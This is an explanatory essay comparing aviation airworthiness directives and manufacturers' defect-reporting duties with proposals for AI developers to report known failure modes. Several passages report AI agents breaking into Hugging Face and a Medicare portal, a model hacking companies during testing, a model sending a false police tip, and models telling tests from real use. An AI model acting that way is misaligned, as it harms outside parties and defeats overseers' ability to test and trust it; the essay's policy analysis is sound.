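# Mandatory notice of known defects: airworthiness directives and whether AI developers should report known failure modes to regulators

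## The question, and three kinds of disclosure

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a legally binding order from an aviation regulator to correct a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. ADs deal with a situation that can arise in any industry with complicated products, in which a company knows that a product in use fails dangerously in certain conditions and outsiders do not. Aviation law specifies whom the company must tell and who must then act.

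Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models can end up in the same situation. Their tests, before and after release, sometimes reveal dangerous behaviour that users have not noticed. In the United States, the law mostly lets the company decide what to do next. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that such a company may have no clear obligation to go public unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule. A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The European Union and California already require some reports, mainly of serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027.

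The company in the situation above knows about a failure mode, which is a repeatable way a system goes wrong under describable conditions, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has happened, such as an aircraft running off the runway because its wheel brake faded above a certain temperature. The brake's tendency to fade at that temperature is the failure mode. Public argument about AI in 2026 has mostly concerned incidents, since those are what outsiders see. Aviation's duty to report also covers failure modes such as the fading brake.

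### The parties

*Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, sets out each party's duties. The manufacturer, meaning the company that holds the design approval (the type certificate), must notify the FAA when it becomes aware of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made. It must also develop a design change that corrects the fault and build that change into new production. An FAA review board decides whether there is an unsafe condition that calls for an AD, and the agency then issues the order. The operator, meaning the airline or owner that flies the aircraft, must comply with every AD that applies to it.

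Accident investigators have a separate job and much less power. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, operators and anyone else who can fix a problem. The FAA explains that recipients need not follow a recommendation, but they must formally reply and give their reasons.

A case in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* illustrates this arrangement. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB made recommendations to the FAA, its Canadian counterpart and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The manufacturer rewrote parts of the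 maintenance manual and sent every DHC-3 operator a message about unapproved seals that could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly. The NTSB closed three of the recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

On the AI side, the developer is the company that trains a model and controls its original version. A deployer is a business or public body that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. The user is the person who interacts with the model, and may be a customer of the developer or the deployer.

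No single body receives reports about AI the way the FAA does about aircraft. The EU has an AI Office inside the European Commission, and California takes reports under a state law. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes US federal channels that have existed since October 2026. A White House task force has put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to flag incidents. The federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency have also published voluntary practices, with channels for sharing what went wrong.

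One of these offices may consider an event reportable when another does not. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report there (the state sued OpenAI over it in November). It also notes that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Some of the year's incidents did receive one, but these investigations were voluntary and limited in scope, and AI has no standing equivalent of the NTSB.

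### Notice, publication and action

People use the word "disclosure" for three different acts, and arguments about AI reporting go wrong when they slide from one to another.

- **Notice to the regulator** gives the facts to a public body that can check them and, if it has the power, order somebody to do something.
- **Notice to operators** warns the people running the product, who can stop, inspect it or work around the fault.
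- **Publication** tells everyone, including competitors, journalists and anybody who would like to exploit the fault.

All three kinds of disclosure must be paired with a duty to act, because disclosure alone does not repair a defect. That duty may fall on someone other than the person who discovered the defect.

In aviation, these acts are separate and their order varies. Once the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it normally publishes a proposed AD, takes comments and then publishes the final rule. When the danger is imminent, it can instead send an emergency AD directly to the registered owners and operators, who must comply at once, and publish the text afterwards. *Airworthiness Directive*, an entry in SKYbrary's online aviation safety reference, adds that an emergency AD binds only the people who actually receive it (those with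 "actual notice", in legal terms). De Havilland also sent its message about the seals to operators, but a manufacturer's message binds them only if the regulator turns its contents into an AD.

An invented case shows how each of the four can happen without the others. A developer supplies a model that clinics use to summarise patients' records. Its testers find that when a record runs past 200 pages, the summary often leaves out drug allergies. If the developer only files a confidential report with the health regulator, the clinics go on trusting the summaries. If it only emails the clinics, the regulator doesn't find out, and a busy clinic may do nothing. If a researcher at the company only puts the result in a conference paper that nobody at the clinics or the regulator reads, the company has published the flaw but no patient is safer. Finally, an engineer might change the software overnight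 so that it splits long records into short ones, and tell no one. That protects later patients, but nobody at the clinics knows to go back and check the summaries that have already gone wrong.

The separation matters because most objections to reporting apply to only some of these acts. If a description of a flaw would help attackers, that is a strong reason against publishing it, a weaker one against telling a few thousand deployers, and a still weaker one against reporting it confidentially to a regulator with good security. The fear of lawsuits, however, arises even if the report goes only to a government office. Hoefer notes that a candid report, with its account of what engineers knew and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

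Complaints about late disclosure in 2026 have concerned both notice to a government and publication. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives an example of each. Australia complained about notice after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. In Fischer and Presta's account, the criticism of Google was about publication. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

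Hoefer describes another case, in which a model that the developer Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police objected to a delay of about two months, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time, and a duty to report known failures would not by itself have led it to detect the tip sooner.

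The Australian government and the Philadelphia police did not operate the models that caused them trouble. Telling them is closer to what American law already requires after a data breach. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 states require companies to notify individuals whose personal information has leaked. Such a notice helps people deal with an event that has already occurred, while notice to operators is supposed to arrive before the event.

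### What an AI model is and how it reaches people

The missing lock ring on the Otter was a required part with a known place in the assembly. Faults in AI models are seldom like that because of how developers make them. A model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that, unlike ordinary software, a model learns how to do a task from data instead of following instructions written by hand.

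Engineers document the training data, the method and the behaviour they want, but no document lists what the model will do with each request, so developers find out by running it. They typically alternate between further training and testing until the results satisfy them. Testing can reveal odd behaviour that nobody designed. Researchers have found, for instance, that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions when people address them in languages that were scarce in the training data. The same safety report, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes model behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

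A developer is still usually better placed than outsiders to find such things. It has the model, the test results and the records of use, while Bengio and colleagues say that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor. But a developer that does not disclose a problem may not know about it. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed in testing.

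Finished models reach people in several ways, and the party able to act changes with each.

Many people use a website or an app to reach a model that runs on computers the developer controls. The developer is then also the operator, so it can sometimes discover and correct a fault without another company having to act. Aviation has little like this, since manufacturers do not fly their customers' aircraft.

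Other firms build the hosted model into their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's system. The firm offering the chatbot is a deployer. It knows its customers and what they use the product for, which the developer may not, but it probably knows far less than the developer about how the model fails.

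Some developers also release open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot change or recall downloaded copies, and it may have no list of who has them. The FAA, by contrast, can write to aircraft owners because they are listed in a register.

### Approval before service

Aircraft designs need approval before they enter service, but most AI models do not. This difference limits the comparison between the two and affects almost every other part of it.

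*Aircraft certification*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the process in Europe. The design organisation presents its project, which must meet the safety requirements in force on the date of application. It proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement, and the agency has to accept the plan. The organisation then carries out analyses, simulations, ground tests and flight tests, and the agency's experts watch some of them. The rules allow five years for the whole process for a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary. The agency issues the type certificate only if it is satisfied. The American process, described in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), has seven phases and continues into production, where the regulator checks that the manufacturer can keep building aircraft that match the approved design.

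Most AI models need no comparable approval before release, except AI in products that need approval anyway, such as medical devices. In June 2026 a presidential order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. By its terms, this section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

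The order may be stricter in practice than its text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders will find that hard to assess, because *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August without releasing it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers. Even on Conner's reading, the order has agencies measure a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it falls under the framework, but they do not certify that the model meets a published safety standard, as an aviation regulator would.

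The FAA can judge a defect report against the design it approved and the requirements that design had to meet. An AI agency may be reading about a product it has never examined, with no agreed account of what the product should do. That makes the aviation duty harder to copy for AI, but it also makes a missing report more serious, because a developer's report may be the first information any public body receives about how a model behaves.

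## What an airworthiness directive is and when one is issued

To oblige operators to act on a reported defect, the FAA has to issue an AD. It must first find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The type design is the FAA-approved specification to which the manufacturer builds every copy of a model. These requirements are in section 39.5 of the aviation regulations, under *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

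### The two findings

Suppose a mechanic drops a heavy tool on an airliner's wing and cracks a spar. That aircraft is unsafe, but the accident doesn't make a crack likely in others of the same type. Under a draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, staff handle one-off faults like this by means other than an AD. If the spar instead cracked because the designers made it too thin, every other aircraft of the type has the same thin spar, so the FAA can order action across the fleet. The order can include aircraft with no crack yet, because the word "develop" in the test covers future damage.

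It can be unclear at first whether a defect affects one aircraft or others too. The lock ring missing from the Otter that crashed near Mutiny Bay might have been one mechanic's mistake, but if the parts or the manual made that mistake easy, other Otters could lack the ring too.

The second finding is usually easier to make for software. Every copy of the same version of a program contains the same mistakes, whereas two spars differ a little in their metal and wear. Copies of an AI model with the same weights also share the same mistakes.

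Because the test concerns the design, an AD can still be necessary after every operator has installed a fix. Under the draft manual, FAA staff should not drop an AD on the manufacturer's assurance that all the aircraft comply. The unsafe design is still approved, and somebody could later undo the modification. Under Part 39, an AD also applies to every aircraft it identifies, even if the owner has altered the part in question.

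### Estimating the risk to a fleet

An investigation can start from a manufacturer's mandatory report, an airline's report of a technical difficulty or the findings of an accident inquiry. For large airliners, an FAA engineer then uses the method in the agency's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* to estimate how many people the fault would kill if nobody ordered a fix. The FAA released a new draft of the handbook for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a parts makers' association.

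For faults that occur at a steady rate, the main calculation multiplies seven quantities. The handbook illustrates it with an invented airliner, the ACME 10P. An entertainment control box above the cabin ceiling has short-circuited nine times, once burning through its case.

| Input | Value in the ACME example |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency of the fault | 9 in 8.64 million flight hours, or about 1.04 per million |
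| Use of each aircraft | 2.1 flight hours a day |
| Average number of aircraft | 335 |
| Time until the last one retires | 12,053 days (33 years) |
| Probability that one fault leads to a crash | 0.005 |
| Share of people aboard who die in such a crash | 0.68 |
| People aboard | 78 |

The first four values imply 8.8 more short circuits over the life of the fleet. The engineer then estimates the probability that a short circuit leads to a crash. One in nine short circuits burned through the case, an assumed 1 in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrolled fire, and 9 in 10 such fires would bring the aircraft down. The product is about 0.005, so 8.8 short circuits imply 0.044 crashes. Multiplying by 0.68 gives 0.03 "weighted events", which are crashes weighted by the share of people aboard who die. Multiplying that by 78 gives 2.3 expected deaths.

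The FAA compares the result with a guideline, which is 3 deaths over the remaining life of the fleet for aircraft carrying 150 people or more, and 0.02 weighted events for smaller aircraft. The two guidelines are equivalent at 150 people (3 divided by 150 is 0.02), but below that size the weighted one is stricter. The ACME 10P would pass on deaths, because 2.3 is below the guideline of 3, but it fails on weighted events, because 0.03 is above the guideline of 0.02. If the FAA counted only deaths, it would tolerate more crashes in models that carry fewer people.

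The individual risk is a separate figure, the chance per flight hour that the fault kills a given person on board. It doesn't depend on the size of the fleet or its remaining life, so it can be high even if only a handful of aircraft have the fault. The guideline is 1 in 10 million. The ACME fault is well below that, at 3.5 in a billion, but the handbook concludes from the fleet figure that an AD is warranted through the ordinary procedure.

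Fatigue cracks need a different calculation because they become more likely with age. The handbook's second example has 53 old cargo aircraft with cracking wing spars. A curve of failures against age predicts that 3.2 of them would develop a fatal crack before retirement if nobody checked for cracks. The engineer estimates that inspectors and ground crew would miss 1 crack in 20. That gives 0.16 weighted events, which is eight times the guideline. The individual risk is about twenty times the guideline for individual risk.

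The remaining outputs help the FAA set priorities and deadlines. A 90-day forecast is used to rank the fault against others. The engineer also adds up the risk that builds while operators are still installing the fix, and can calculate how many days it would take to reach the guideline. In the ACME case, the manufacturer needs a year to prepare kits and proposes two more years for operators to install them. The aircraft would fly for an average of two years before repair, and the risk over that time comes to 0.003 weighted events, which is acceptable. If the individual risk exceeds 1 in a million per flight hour, the FAA considers urgent action. Above 1 in 100,000, an airliner should not carry paying passengers for any period.

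These figures depend on engineers' judgement. The 1 in 20 chance of an uncontrolled fire is an assumption, and the worksheet for the same example gives 1 in 4. Using 1 in 4 would raise the total fivefold, to 0.15. The handbook advises engineers to rerun the calculation with high and low values. It also warns them against inflating their estimates, because that would divert limited resources to less serious faults.

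Under a draft FAA policy statement, the risk figure is one factor among several, so the guidelines do not decide a case on their own, and the FAA can issue an AD before the analysis. In a 2022 review, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the method as an initial attempt at systematic assessment. They also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method, and recommended that the agency designate several.

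An AI regulator could probably get some of these inputs from a developer's usage records. But the share of people who die in a given kind of crash comes from past accident records, and AI has no comparable records.

### Three procedures

The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three procedures the agency can choose from after its review board finds that an unsafe condition needs an AD.

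In the ordinary procedure, transport department policy normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a proposed AD, and the FAA answers substantive comments in the final rule. The final rule cannot add requirements that the public had no fair chance to comment on. In the draft manual's example, if the FAA proposes modifying the tail wheel, the final rule cannot also require modifying the main landing gear.

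If operators must finish the work in less than 60 days, there is no time to take comments first, so the FAA can publish a final rule immediately and take them afterwards. It issues emergency airworthiness directives only for dangers too urgent to wait for publication in the Federal Register.

Federal law lets an agency skip prior public comment only for good cause. Under the draft manual, the FAA's own slowness is not good cause, and staff must not set artificially short deadlines to qualify. They must also justify each requirement in an urgent order separately. If airlines need to inspect a component this week and replace it within two years, the FAA would normally order the inspections at once and put the replacement through the ordinary procedure. It must then label the urgent order an interim measure.

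### What an AD requires, and what happens if operators ignore it

An AD identifies the products it covers and describes the unsafe condition. It can require inspections or other work, such as replacing a part, and can limit how the product is operated. Sometimes it makes a manufacturer's service document part of its requirements. If the two conflict, the operator must follow the AD.

The deadline depends on how the fault develops. If cracks appear at 10,000 landings, the FAA might require a first inspection before 5,000. Some aircraft will already have passed that point, and grounding them may be unnecessary, so the order usually gives them a grace period. How long depends on how urgent the fault is, the supply of parts and the airlines' normal maintenance schedules. Deadlines can be set in flight hours, landings or calendar time. Corrosion, for example, needs a calendar deadline because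 it continues while an aircraft sits in a hangar.

Anyone may propose an alternative way to comply with a directive, or a different deadline, that provides an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves. An operator may also get permission to fly an aircraft to a repair base.

Operating an aircraft that does not meet an applicable airworthiness directive (AD) violates section 39.7, and section 39.9 makes each flight a separate violation. In March 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty against Southwest Airlines. The agency said Southwest had flown 46 Boeing 737s on 59,791 flights over about nine months without inspections for fuselage cracks that an AD required. After discovering the lapse, it flew the same aircraft another 1,451 times over the next nine days. Six of the 46 had cracks. FAA inspectors told Congress that their supervisor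 had let the aircraft keep flying. The airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

### How an order crosses borders

FAA directives bind the operators of aircraft on the US register. If a Japanese airline flies a Boeing on the Japanese register, Japan's aviation authority decides what the airline must do. In practice, most authorities rely on the authority that approved the design, which is mainly responsible for the type's safety worldwide. International rules oblige the United States to share safety information with other countries, so the FAA sends its ADs to those that have American-made aircraft on their registers. It also alerts foreign authorities before it issues an emergency AD or takes another major safety action.

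For foreign designs, the FAA receives the order from the home country's aviation authority and decides for itself whether to issue an American AD, which may simply require compliance with the foreign order. The FAA can also issue an AD when the home authority has issued nothing. In that case, the draft manual requires staff to contact that authority early in the investigation and to explain in the AD why the FAA acted independently.

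### The A320 software order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected this after four to five seconds, according to the French accident investigators' notice, the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries and the other 102 on board were unhurt, according to the *NTSB Report* (2025). The crew diverted towards Tampa.

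At first this could have looked like a one-off fault. Airliners of this family have elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the surfaces that control pitch. According to the airline's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, technicians identified one of these computers as the cause, replaced it, tested the system and cleared it for service. Airbus then traced the problem to one model of the computer running software version L104. Other aircraft had the same combination, which satisfied the second part of the test.

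On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus alerted operators, EASA issued an emergency AD as the authority responsible for the design, and the FAA issued its own. Around 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed the work, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counts 2,007 affected aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need a modification or replacement. The order barred operators of the others from switching to the faulty configuration.

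Operators had to return each aircraft to an earlier software version, L103+, by replacing or modifying its L104 computers. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that on newer aircraft this essentially reversed a recent update and took at most a few hours, while older ones needed new hardware. The FAA estimated three hours of labour at $85 an hour, or $255 per aircraft and $140,250 for the US fleet, but had no reliable figure for parts.

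EASA's order took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to a copy posted on an aviation forum, *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320*. After that, airlines had to finish the work before an affected aircraft's next flight. The FAA's version took effect when each owner or operator received it, and required the work before further flight. Both allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work.

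The orders gave operators little explanation of the cause. They described the event, named a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor and warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move violently enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. They did not mention solar radiation, although the Airbus alert quoted by AeroInside attributed the vulnerability to solar flares. The BEA notice instead linked the event to a switchover between two of the computers. Both accounts could be true if corrupted data triggered the switchover, but the orders do not settle the matter. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers point to the switchover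 and dispute the solar explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

Airlines could comply without resolving any of this, because they needed to know only which computers were affected, what to install and by when. The regulators consulted the public after the repairs. The FAA published its order in the Federal Register on 5 January 2026, 38 days after sending it (the draft manual sets a limit of 30), and invited comments until 19 February. EASA consulted for two weeks in April, and in July it replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive accepts later computers as well as L103+ and requires a change to the flight manual, but gives the same account of the cause.

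### Aircraft outside the system

By default, ADs cover only aircraft with a type certificate, and under an FAA circular this holds even for ADs that concern an engine or propeller. A new design in flight test has no type certificate yet, so it flies under an experimental certificate, which the FAA issues for purposes such as research and showing compliance with the airworthiness rules (eCFR, *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*). The maker of a test aircraft can therefore know about a serious fault without the FAA issuing an AD, because there is no approved design or fleet in service to correct. Other rules have to protect the crew and people on the ground.

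An AD also does not apply to home-built aircraft unless it expressly includes them. According to the hobby magazine Kitplanes, some parts makers want a defective part removed from every aircraft but refuse home-builders the warranty coverage they give other owners, on the ground that ADs do not apply to home-built aircraft.

An experimental certificate alone does not exempt an aircraft, because the exclusion depends on the design. If a certified A320 flies under an experimental certificate to test a new antenna, an AD for that model still applies unless the AD says otherwise.

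An AI rule that followed part 39 and applied only from release would leave a large gap, because it would not cover a model still in development, even if its tests were already affecting people outside the company. The Gemini hacks and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both happened during tests.

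## When a manufacturer counts as knowing of a defect

The FAA can assess a fault only if someone reports it, and it relies heavily on manufacturers to do so. US aviation regulations (14 CFR 21.3) require manufacturers to report the defects they become aware of, but largely leave them to decide when they have become aware of one.

Boeing first heard of a broken bearing in the engine mount of an MD-11 freighter in 2002 and decided in 2007 that such failures were not a safety issue. In November 2025 an engine tore off an MD-11 during take-off, and 15 people died.

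### The American rule

The FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) explains the two reporting duties in section 21.3. A manufacturer should report any failure, malfunction or defect that has already led to an event listed in the regulation, such as a fire, a leak of flammable fluid, a brake failure or a flight control malfunction. Once a product has left the manufacturer's quality system (the checks it makes before releasing a product), the manufacturer should also report any defect that could lead to one of those events, even if none has happened yet.

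A manufacturer that finds a cracked brake part on the production line can scrap it and tell nobody. If the company then realises that aircraft in service have parts with the same crack, it must report the defect, even though every brake still works. This duty to report what could happen is more relevant to AI than the duty to report what has happened, because it covers failure modes that have not yet caused an incident.

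A manufacturer need not report a failure that someone else has already reported to the FAA, or one that the manufacturer itself determines was caused by improper maintenance or use. The FAA's examples exempt an engine that shuts down safely because of poor maintenance, but not a nut that cracks because of a hidden flaw while a mechanic is tightening it exactly as instructed.

The manufacturer also decides, in effect, when the deadline starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it must report within 24 hours "after it has determined" that a reportable failure, malfunction or defect has occurred. The deadline doesn't limit how long the company may take to make that determination. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* likewise has the company collect information, monitor and investigate before it determines whether it needs to report.

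Parts break on aircraft every day, and most of the breakages are harmless. If the reporting period began whenever a broken part arrived, manufacturers would have to file reports before they understood what they were reporting.

### Data, suspicion and conclusion

Suppose that over two years, airlines send an aircraft maker five cracked fuel valves. At first the company has only five entries in a repairs database, which nobody has read together. Then an engineer notices the pattern and suspects that a cracked valve could leak fuel onto a hot engine. Tests support the suspicion, and the company's safety board concludes that the valves could cause a fire. Under section 21.3, the company's 24 hours to report start when the board reaches that conclusion.

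Now suppose the board skips the tests and decides the cracks are harmless. The company has not concluded that there is a reportable defect, but a competent board with the same five valves would have. Lawyers distinguish a company's actual knowledge from its constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats it as knowing because it should have worked it out. As worded, the deadline in section 21.3 depends on actual knowledge, so the careless board has not missed it.

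The same distinction will matter for an AI developer, whose logs may contain plenty of evidence of a failure that nobody has looked at.

### The European rule

European manufacturers have a similar duty under point 21.A.3A of the EU's rules on aircraft design and production. A company must report any failure, malfunction, defect or other occurrence "of which it is aware" that has resulted or may result in an unsafe condition. Manufacturers have 72 hours to report instead of 24. If the hazard is immediate and particularly serious, under EASA's guidance they should contact the authority at once with whatever information they have and send the full report later.

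Under both the European and American rules, the time to report starts only once someone at the company has made a judgment about the problem. In Europe, the 72 hours start when the company identifies that the occurrence may lead to a possible unsafe condition. That sounds closer to suspicion than to conclusion, and in the valve example the 72 hours might well start before the tests were finished. The difference from the American rule is smaller than this suggests, because the American duty also covers defects that could cause a listed event, and under EASA's guidance a company is usually "aware" once it has determined that the event is reportable.

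The European rule requires more of the company before then. The company must have a system for collecting and analysing reports, including those of near misses and hazards, and use it to look for adverse trends. If a part's failure could lead to an unsafe condition, the company should, under the guidance, investigate until it understands exactly what happened and how it affects safety. It should also keep every safety-related report, because a report's significance may only become obvious later.

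After notifying the authority, the company has 30 days to say whether it confirms the unsafe condition, what it has found so far and what it proposes to do. EASA encourages companies to complete the analysis within three months, but warns that rushing it can harm safety.

These requirements make it harder for a manufacturer to remain unaware of a defect by leaving its data unread, but they offer less protection when the manufacturer reads the data and misjudges it, as Boeing did with the MD-11.

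### How Boeing misjudged the MD-11 bearing

McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11, and Boeing became responsible for the aircraft when it bought the company in 1997. Each wing engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. A spherical bearing sits in holes through two metal lugs near the back of the pylon, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a steel collar called the race. In the original design, a groove for lubricant ran around the inside of the race.

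Fatigue cracks could start at the edge of the groove and spread until the race split in two. The halves could then slide out of place and change how the lugs shared the load, which could make the lugs bend or crack.

Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Boeing knew, drawing on testimony and documents from an NTSB hearing in May 2026. Boeing received the first report in 2002, after an airline found a bearing race broken in half and the forward lug bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) between the tops of the lugs. Boeing told the airline to replace the bearing immediately and the whole bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next major maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its process for safety problems in service, in which an internal board reviews the problem and the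 company reports it to the FAA.

In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race, on a different airline's aircraft, and this time a lug had cracked. The aircraft had completed only 6,058 cycles of take-off and landing. Boeing judged the crack too large to smooth out and recommended a new bulkhead. It also sent the case to its safety board, which concluded that the problem was "not a safety issue".

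Boeing told the FAA that a failed bearing would not cause the lug joint to fail, because its analysis showed practically no growth in a lug crack, and if one lug did fail, the other would hold. Boeing also said that mechanics were inspecting the assembly every 30 months and would find any problem.

The argument about the second lug depends on the two lugs failing independently, so that whatever breaks one leaves the other sound. The same bearing sat in both lugs, so a broken race could overload either one. On the aircraft that crashed, fatigue cracks in the holes led both lugs to fracture.

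The argument about inspections was also weak. The bearings are deep inside the mount, and mechanics have trouble seeing a problem without removing the engine (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, an Associated Press report on the investigators' documents).

The board may also not have known the most important fact, that mechanics had found a crack in the lug. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that news of the crack never reached the safety process, and that if it had, "the determination might very well have been different". This is a little puzzling, since Boeing's stated reasons included an analysis of lug cracks. The board may have seen a calculation about a hypothetical crack without learning of the real one.

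Boeing's files may not settle the matter, because the company no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure or complete records of the other cases it knew about. Scott Hirsch, a senior director at Boeing, could not explain how colleagues had decided at the time which cases to report, but he testified that the cases would be reportable today.

The cracked lug might have been reportable in 2007 regardless of whether Boeing thought the engine could come off. Section 21.3's list includes significant defects in the aircraft's primary structure caused by, for example, fatigue or corrosion. The pylon's supplier had classified the lugs, though not the bearings, as structural elements whose failure could be catastrophic. To report a cracked lug, Boeing would only have had to recognise the crack and decide that it was "significant". Once Boeing treated the case as a bearing failure, it had to predict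 how a broken bearing would affect the rest of the mount, and its prediction was wrong.

### What the airlines learned

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and told operators about the change in a service letter in May 2008. Manufacturers normally use service letters for information and put potentially serious safety problems in service bulletins. In the letter, Boeing described one incident, did not mention the cracked lug, and assured operators that existing inspections were enough to detect a complete failure of the race. UPS read the letter and decided no action was necessary.

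Within nine months Boeing heard of three more bearing failures. One was on a UPS aircraft, and Boeing attached it to the 2007 case instead of opening a new one. In another, the lugs had deformed and left a gap of 0.027 inches, though an electromagnetic test found no cracks.

Boeing revised the letter in February 2011. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026, Boeing now told operators of four failures on three aircraft and said that, in its view, such a failure would not endanger the flight. It recommended the redesigned bearing as a replacement for an unserviceable one, but operators could still fit the old type. Like the original letter, the revision did not mention the damage to the lugs, and UPS again made no changes.

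UPS has since blamed Boeing's advice. Boeing wrote a better inspection procedure and put it in the maintenance manual, but Funk reports that it never added the procedure to the approved maintenance schedule, which would have made the inspection compulsory. UPS managers told the hearing that they would have taken the problem more seriously if they had known about the lugs.

UPS has an interest in saying this, though nobody disputes the omission from the letters. But UPS knew that one of its own bearings had failed, and the company that maintained its aircraft said UPS had asked mechanics to look for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all had some part in the accident.

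The 2007 conclusion may also have influenced a later decision. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first advanced structural inspection of 104 critical parts of the MD-11, including the lugs, from 19,900 cycles to 29,260, which would let airlines combine more of their major maintenance. Boeing supported the request with fatigue calculations from the aircraft's certification, although the lug that mechanics found cracked in 2007 had completed less than a third of the original 19,900 cycles. The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer's analysis and safety reports when it reviews such requests, and it approved this one.

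On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976 began its take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. The aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, so the inspection would have been due under the old limit but was still more than 8,000 cycles away under the new one. The left engine and its pylon broke off just after the nose lifted. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet and crashed in an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

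When UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s afterwards, it found broken races on three. UPS retired its fleet, while FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s in May 2026, after the FAA approved a plan under which operators replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles.

As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause or published its final report. In closing remarks at the hearing, the chair of the NTSB (2026) hoped to release the report by May 2027 at the latest. The NTSB could still divide responsibility differently than the witnesses did.

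### Who knew about the ten earlier failures

After the crash, investigators found ten earlier failures of these bearings. No one had known of all ten before then. Boeing knew of seven and the FAA of four, but both knew of only two. Neither knew of the tenth, which occurred on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022.

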